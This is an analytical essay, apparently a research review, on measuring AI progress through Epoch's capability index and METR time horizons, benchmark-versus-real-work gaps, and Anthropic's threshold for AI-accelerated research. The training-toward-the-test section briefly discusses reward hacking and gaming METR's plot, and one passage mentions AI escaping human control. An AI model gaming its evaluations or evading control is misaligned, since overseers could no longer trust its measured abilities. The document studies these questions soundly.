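Better algorithms raise *b*. To estimate *k*, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe but differ in computing power. The estimates averaged 0.168. Ten times the computing power therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, which is about 9 ECI points. Each further 9 points takes another tenfold increase.

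But if we put this expression for *C* into the formula for the horizon, we get

horizon = exp(3.69(*k* ln *F* + *b*) − 4.58), which is proportional to *F*^(3.69*k*), or about *F*^0.62

Each tenfold increase in computing power now multiplies the horizon by about 4.2, so exponential growth in computing power produces exponential growth in the horizon. The estimate of *k* is rough, ranging from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, which puts the exponent between 0.44 and 0.74. But any positive exponent leads to the same conclusion.

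So neither Thorstad's objection nor the opposite argument from METR's exponential chart can rest on the shape of a curve alone. Part of the objection still holds when capability is measured by horizon. With an exponent below 1, doubling the computing power gives only about one and a half times the horizon, so each extra hour of horizon takes more computing power than the last.

An intelligence explosion depends on feedback, though, and describing that feedback requires no unit of capability. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) produced a model that doubled the speed of further progress. If the first increase took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three months, and any number of them would fit into two years until progress hit some physical limit. The timing would be the same whether we measured each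 increase as 9 ECI points or as a fourfold longer horizon. So an explosion is possible even if gains on an index are linear, and exponential gains in the horizon need not produce one if longer horizons do little to speed up research.

### Lewis's case against any vertical axis

Lewis thinks no formula will produce a good vertical axis for capability. An axis needs a link from the test result to what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and another from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, even if both links are loose, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better. Claims about how much better one pupil is require both links to be almost exact.

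Equal steps on a scale sometimes mean equal gains. Somebody who runs 100 metres in half the time is about twice as fast. A footballer who runs faster is also better, other things being equal, but footballing ability has no natural unit and does not rise in proportion to running speed.

Equal steps on the ECI do not even correspond to fixed changes in test results, because benchmarks such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI have different slopes. As a remedy, Lewis considers using only benchmarks with the same slope. Each step would then raise the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount on every question, much as 100 points of chess rating change a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent. The scale would have proper units, but they would measure success at answering benchmark questions. Chess players can accept that kind of unit because being good at chess is more or less the same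 as winning games, but there is more to being good at mathematics or software engineering than answering benchmark questions.

According to Lewis, Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI, but holds that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. Lewis compares this to asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145. Both steps are 15 points because of how psychologists construct the scale, and no further fact about intelligence makes them equal.

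A further difficulty with AI is that people build benchmarks in response to models, replacing saturated tests with new ones on which the leading models differ. Lewis imagines AI progress slowing down while each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability than the last. Models would go from low to high scores on the new benchmarks as quickly as before, so progress could look steady. It could also look steady if progress were speeding up and new benchmarks covered increasingly wide ranges. The ECI's equation can distinguish these cases only by assuming the common S-curve.

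Education researchers face a similar problem when they join tests for different school years into one scale. Children's learning appears to speed up or slow down over the school years depending on the method used. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI's data covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, according to Lewis.

Time horizons have a fixed unit and a true zero, but Lewis shows that treating them as amounts of capability still gives implausible results. After METR corrected its method in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The 426-minute difference would make Opus 4.6, which Cotra notes came only two and a half months later, a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the advance would still be 40% as large as everything before it.

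Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might quickly answer an exam question that would take an educated amateur weeks with the textbooks, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon, which has grown roughly linearly, is a closer measure of capability than the horizon itself. METR's data fit this reading, since the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost in a straight line with the share of METR's tasks it completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points.

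### What hours are good for

A defender of time horizons can accept all of this and still argue that the horizon is worth knowing for its own sake. Employers pay for skilled work by the hour. Even without a theory of capability, a firm that wants to hand over two-day jobs has a practical reason to care whether an AI's horizon on such jobs is two hours or two days. On this view, "the horizon doubled" and "the horizon is growing exponentially" are both true, but neither implies that AI has become twice as capable or twice as useful. Lewis agrees that task length is a reasonable candidate measure of economic usefulness but considers the link loose.

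The practical meaning of a time horizon also becomes less clear as horizons get longer. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can take over a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

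Another reply is that people mostly want to know *when* AI will reach some level, and dates do not depend on the scale. If a model overtakes GPT-5 in June, that date is the same on every scale that ranks models in the same order. Fast growth also makes errors in the measured level less important. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true horizons would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later. The delay would be almost two years at the original doubling time of seven months, and one year at the recent 3.6 months.

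Forecasting *future* dates, however, requires assuming a shape for the curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of growth to METR's version 1.1 data. The models predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. METR also sees a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, since it could do tasks of any length. If so, the horizon must at some point start to grow faster than exponentially. The formula linking the horizon to the ECI would then stop working, because it gives a finite horizon for every finite capability, and METR's chart would shoot upwards even if the ECI kept rising in a straight line.

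Lewis accepts some comparisons of gaps. People can often roughly rank large differences without a unit. For example, they can judge that the United States differs much more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. It is similarly reasonable to say that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. But the claim that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before needs much finer distinctions.

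### Does each doubling of the horizon count the same?

METR's original equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In one of their models, they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve *f*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

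Each AI has its own *α*, while *β* and *f* are the same for all AIs. The curve *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line.

For most task lengths, each doubling in length makes a task harder for an AI by roughly the same amount, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones. A small improvement can therefore carry an AI past 50% success on most tasks in that range at once, which greatly increases its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

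To check that the bend was not an accident of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks when fitting their models, then predicted the results on those tasks. Both of their models were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the methods almost agree for the strongest AIs. So the flat stretch mainly affects how to read the progress of 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend as a whole.

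Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability, using a version of *α* from their fuller model, without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic axis (an *R*² of 0.996), and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability, in units of log-odds, than of human time. This gives some support to the idea that equal distances on METR's logarithmic axis are equal steps in some quantity. But that quantity is still success on METR's tasks, and it has grown roughly linearly.

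Nguyen and Fithian's data included no tasks longer than about 30 hours. They see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay roughly straight beyond that, and another stretch where difficulty barely rises with human time would make horizons jump again. METR's newest suite contains much longer tasks, and its horizon of about a working week is beyond the range they analyzed.

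### Firm doubling times and shaky levels

METR has examined its own statistical choices as well. METR's March 2026 note recalculated horizons in many ways, often focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then closest to the top of the task suite. Most of the reasonable alternatives made the 50% horizons of recent models shorter:

| Change to the calculation | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use another plausible curve for success against task length | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
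| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to 7 |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the leading models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The last adjustment matters because the human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates come within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve those tasks.

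In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance than the real data. METR's S-curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the whole curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon, almost doubled.

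The regularisation mistake METR corrected that month worked in a similar way. It made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth as well as the latest figures.

These effects are large when judging whether a model has reached a particular number of hours, but small compared with the speed of the trend. A 40% cut is about three quarters of a doubling, which the leading models would make up in a little over three months at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated for the period since 2023.

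ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 by treating the human times as uncertain. If those times were all wrong by as much as individual testers typically differ, horizons would be longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and horizons measured against a tester of constant skill would have doubled faster than METR reports.

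However, the doubling time is robust only for a given definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. The horizon doubled every 1.9 months by this definition, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. These rates amount to about 80-fold and 3.4-fold growth per year. The difference is probably because the success curves for people and AIs fall at similar rates as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in the AI greatly increases the task length at which the curves cross.

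### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of record ECI scores had changed, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared one straight line through their scores with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The two lines fitted better than one, even after a penalty for their extra flexibility. The Bayes factor was 5.7, so a reader who started with even odds should now think a break nearly six times as likely as no break. But the 90% interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

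A smooth change of scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove an abrupt change of speed. It multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. However, 17 points over four years are too few to show that the change was abrupt, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A gentle upward curve, which a different scale could straighten, might fit just as well, and Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth.

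Growth in time horizons also seems to have sped up at about that time. Epoch AI found that their growth rate rose 40% in October 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a possible fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, which would be a 75% increase in the growth rate. The figures in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) suggest a more gradual speedup, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

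Such a break could appear by chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated data. When the data included a doubling of speed, the method usually detected it within two or three months at a moderate level of noise. When the data included no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm with that average error rate should raise someone's confidence that one had occurred only from 50% to about 72%. On the real data, the method also put the break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the paper's alarm threshold of 2. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

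Lewis suggests that the ECI and time horizons may share a fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, around the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. An index that relies more and more on those benchmarks will show faster progress for models that are especially good at them. In the ECI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, shows no acceleration.

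METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly tasks that last only seconds, and most of the rest require many steps. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If it improves to 97% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate by only two percentage points. Models reached the longer tasks around the time progress seemed to speed up, so steady improvement in single steps could have produced the apparent speed-up.

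Lewis calls this account of the ECI far from conclusive. Even if it is right, the speed-up would still be real for somebody who cares about finished work, since the AI in the example does complete more long tasks. But it does mean that the two measures are not independent evidence that capability is growing faster. The record has kept rising quickly since then, from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. That is about 20 points, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 13 to 18 a year for the period after the break. Epoch AI changed its method in between, and two end points cannot show when or why the pace changed, so claims of a newer acceleration, such as the one at Anthropic since October 2025, need separate evidence.

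## Whether the scores predict real work

An index score or a time horizon matters to the risk argument only if it helps predict what a model can do outside the test. A score can overstate a model's success at real work and still be useful for comparing models. Suppose every model's success rate is half as high on real jobs as on test tasks. A model that scores 60% would then finish only 30% of real jobs, but the scores would still rank the models correctly and show how fast they are improving. If the success rate instead falls by half for one company's models and by nine tenths for another's, the ranking may also be wrong, and no single correction would fix it.

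### How test tasks differ from jobs

The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Real work often has none of these properties. An engineer asked to "make the sign-up page less confusing" must find out what confuses people, ask colleagues why the page looks as it does, and decide when it is good enough. A benchmark designer has to remove most of these steps so that a program can score the result and every test-taker starts with the same information.

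METR's researchers acknowledged from the start that their tasks differ systematically from real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic, quotes their list of the differences. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

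Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change on their own or mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had about three of these features, and none had more than eight. Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, so a time horizon measured on clean tasks overstates the length of messy tasks that models can complete. But models had improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. It is not known whether that holds for work much messier than the tasks in the study.

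The choice of tasks may also affect the trend. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years, which keeps the test informative for longer. But this also gives the suite an unusually large share of work that is about to become possible, so success rates on it could rise faster than on work in general.

### When people judge the code

Software is a good place to check automatic scores because tests and human reviewers can assess the same code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, or 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. When METR ran those tests on the model's code, it passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.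 METR considers this similar to the pass rate expected from the model's time horizon of about an hour.

METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged (added to the project) as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original job took. So the model had done much of the work on those four tasks but had finished none of them. However, the sample was small, the two projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

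METR (2026) ran a larger study in March 2026 with four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

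Even with this allowance, the acceptance rate was 24 points below the automatic score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to poor code quality, changes that broke other code, and some changes that did not solve the problem. Maintainers also looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. That rate may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change.

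The gap also varied between models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than that of Anthropic's models. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

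METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might prevent many of the complaints. The acceptance rate is a reasonable guide for an employer who wants finished work today, but a low rate is less reassuring about what a model could do if people put more effort into using it.

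### Horizons outside software

Time horizons differ far more between fields than between scoring by tests and scoring by reviewers. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with between two and three hours on the software suite.

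A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for visual computer use grew as fast as the latest horizons on METR's own suite, which double roughly every 3.6 months, visual computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind. So a very large gap in skill can amount to a fairly short delay. But this assumes that the growth rates are equal, and a single ratio between two fields provides no evidence about whether they are.

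Some kinds of work may have no horizon. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR would expect price to be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes an engineer, and it has no explanation for the result. METR divides by the slope *β* to find a 50% horizon, so the horizon is undefined if *β* is zero. In that case, a model that succeeds at 30% of short jobs also succeeds at 30% of long ones, and its success rate never crosses 50%.

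### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

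In the same report, METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with models having produced no useful designs, unless the bar is lower than what METR's staff would want to use. Either way, models that can complete about half of METR's week-long technical tasks are at best marginal at designing evaluations, which is part of METR's own work. Models also seem to be getting better at it, though Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

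### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their own staff handing real work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below give these figures. The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from them using METR's equation, treating every task in a band as if its length were the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

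| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is 2.2 hours, about an eighteenth of the working week that the best models reach on METR's newest suite. But it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The implied 80% horizon barely changed, because the agents gained more on long tasks than on shorter ones. It is also the least reliable number in the table, because it lies far outside both bands.

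In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the in-house figures to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about current AI. Naam compares horizons at 80% reliability, taking Google's in-house figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the models that the companies used, Naam's estimates are 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

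Naam's long horizons are estimates converted from ECI scores into METR's hours, not direct measurements. The conversion uses the kind of formula fitted in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Relying on this conversion is probably not the main weakness. If the latest 50% horizon is 40 hours and 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the 80% horizon is 8 hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

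A bigger problem is that the two kinds of horizon may be measured in different people's hours. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in its one small comparison. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the company's systems, the same tasks would be much longer on METR's scale. Correcting for this would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to somewhere between 2 and 7.

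METR checks that people can complete its tasks, but the companies' tasks may also include some that nobody could complete as described. Naam lists this objection among the responses to the essay. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve as gentle as the one implied for October, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human code that their own projects had already merged, so by that standard human programmers might have no 80% horizon either.

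Staff also choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so better choices could explain part of the improvement. The change could equally have hidden some of the improvement, if staff gave agents harder tasks as they came to trust them more.

The ratio of 33 therefore compares two different quantities and does not measure an error in METR's chart. Naam is right, more narrowly, that a reader would be far off in taking "a horizon of one working week" to mean that a company can hand an agent a week of its own research and expect a usable result half the time. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) similarly finds that AI is automating some components of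 AI research while humans remain involved.

At 80% reliability, the OpenAI data are consistent with Naam's claim that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the chart shows, but at 50% reliability they show growth not far from METR's.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, many of them in design, video or 3D modelling. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 41.3% and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

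Someone who knew only the models' ECI scores could have predicted their order here. Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174 and Astra has 169. Opus 5.5 is so close to Astra that their order differs between the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, so one would expect roughly a tie between them.

The size of the gap is harder to predict. If the Remote Labor Index behaves like other benchmarks in the ECI's equation, its slope *α* determines how much a 5-point lead raises the score. A model 5 points ahead of Astra should score about 28% if the slope is as gentle as WeirdML's (0.08) and about 43% if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's (0.21). Earlier results narrow this range. The leading models of October 2025 had an ECI of about 150, so the rise from 2.5% then to Astra's 21% at an ECI of 169 implies a slope of 0.12 and a score of 33% for Fable 5.2. If Astra's ECI is instead 166, as Epoch AI once listed it, the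 prediction rises to 46%.

The actual 41.3% lies between these two predictions. So the gap was roughly predictable, but only for someone who already had results from the Remote Labor Index itself. An ECI score by itself would not have told anyone whether Astra completes 2%, 20% or 80% of freelance projects. (It is not a fully independent test of Epoch AI's work either, since the four-axis version of the ECI includes the Remote Labor Index.)

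Time horizons did worse at predicting the level of performance. Astra's horizon of about a working week, applied to freelance work, implies that it would succeed at half of week-long projects and most of the shorter ones. This prediction probably failed partly because so many of the projects involve visual work, for which METR found much shorter horizons.

These results are also evidence that recent progress extends beyond work that programs can check. People judge the freelance projects, and the best success rate on them rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

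### Training towards the test

Training that raises the general factor, *F*, improves results everywhere. Training can also raise only *e*, the part of a score specific to one benchmark. This happens most crudely when a model memorises the answers, and more subtly when it practises on problems that resemble the test.

*How to game the METR plot* explains how this could work for time horizons. According to the post, METR's original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, and most came from cybersecurity contests. The topics of the tasks in HCAST, the suite's main source, are public, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. The model would really be better at cybersecurity, but its longer horizon would suggest a matching improvement in other work of that length. METR's later suites are larger, so a single topic has less influence.

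Combining dozens of benchmarks in an index limits the effect of raising *e* on any one of them, but not the effect of a feature that nearly all of them share. Most benchmarks use a program to score answers, so skill at work that a program can check raises almost every score and becomes part of the general factor. Developers train directly for this skill through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and training reinforces those that pass. If the benchmarks include hardly any uncheckable work, no statistical method can separate general capability from capability at checkable work. METR warned in its 2025 update that optimising for automatic scores might encourage reward hacking and might not bring equal gains in productivity.

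A defender of the scores can reply that much of the work that matters can be checked by a program. This includes much of programming and mathematics, and whether an attack on a computer system succeeded. These skills are also among the most relevant to an AI that improves its own design or escapes human control. An attacker's code does not need good documentation. METR suggests that documentation and formatting standards may matter less when AIs write the software, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because such standards help as projects grow.

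More kinds of work may also become automatically checkable. METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality even though no test rewarded it. If AI models become good enough at judging messy work, developers can use their assessments as rewards in training, and the gap between automatic scores and human judgement may turn out to be temporary.

This reply would be stronger if models were reliably good at whatever a program can check, but OpenAI's in-house results are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Engineers can test inference code by running it, so knowing that a task was checkable was not enough alone to predict that the agents would succeed.

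## Using an index to detect AI speeding up its own development

I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines as a thought experiment about "intelligence". In 2026, Anthropic turned the idea into a test. The company plots its models' scores on a capability index against time. If the slope of the line doubles, and AI is plausibly the reason, Anthropic has reached one of its own warning thresholds.

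### The index and the threshold

The index, now called AECI, is a version of the ECI that Anthropic computes from its own data. Anthropic described it as an internal "fork" of the ECI in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. AECI uses the same item response theory as the original. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. That is far more than the ECI's founding study used.

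Besides having more data, Anthropic can score models that it has not released. If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first in those models. But outsiders cannot inspect most of the benchmarks or recalculate the scores. The two indices are also not interchangeable. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on the AECI and 147 on Epoch AI's index.

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version, two conditions have to hold:

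1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A threshold on the *rate* of progress can give a warning before AI fully automates research. Anthropic's February risk report argued that catastrophe from a model automating research was very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

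The first condition depends only on the ratio of two slopes, so changing the index's zero point or unit size does not affect it, although a nonlinear rescaling would. The second condition is about causes, which slopes cannot show.

### One model above the line

Anthropic's results from April 2026 show how hard it is to read a slope from a few models. Mythos Preview, which is larger than the company's Opus models, scored well above the existing trend. Anthropic fitted two straight lines that met at an earlier model, and compared their slopes. It tried this with the break at two different models:

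| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The scores are the same in both rows. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, so in the second row one unusually good model almost entirely determines the steeper line. In the first row, the same jump is spread over a longer period. Anthropic said at the time that AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of its overall progress, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

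Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7. The trend through Opus 4.6, now fitted to eight models, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Dividing by the slope turns these gaps into time:

1.0 / 13.6 ≈ 0.07 years, or about four weeks

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was roughly on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos was above the trend because of its size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he argues that the gap between the two models is a rough measure of what Anthropic gained by moving to a larger model. That gain would occur once, and progress would then continue at the old pace from a higher level.

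Opus 4.7 was weak evidence against an acceleration, though. Its developers probably had little time to benefit from using Mythos, and help with research takes months to show up in a finished model. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic fits that to record scores and Mythos Preview still held the record. Distinguishing a jump from a lasting change of pace required seeing the models that came after Mythos, and many of those were inside the company.

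### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used those models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

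METR's main analysis found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean that hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

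METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence besides the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR regards the link to broader real-world ability as uncertain. News reports often left out this restriction. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

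Unreleased models made much of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. The internal models are too far above the old trend to fit that reading, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, dating a model two months too late hides 2.3 points of progress.

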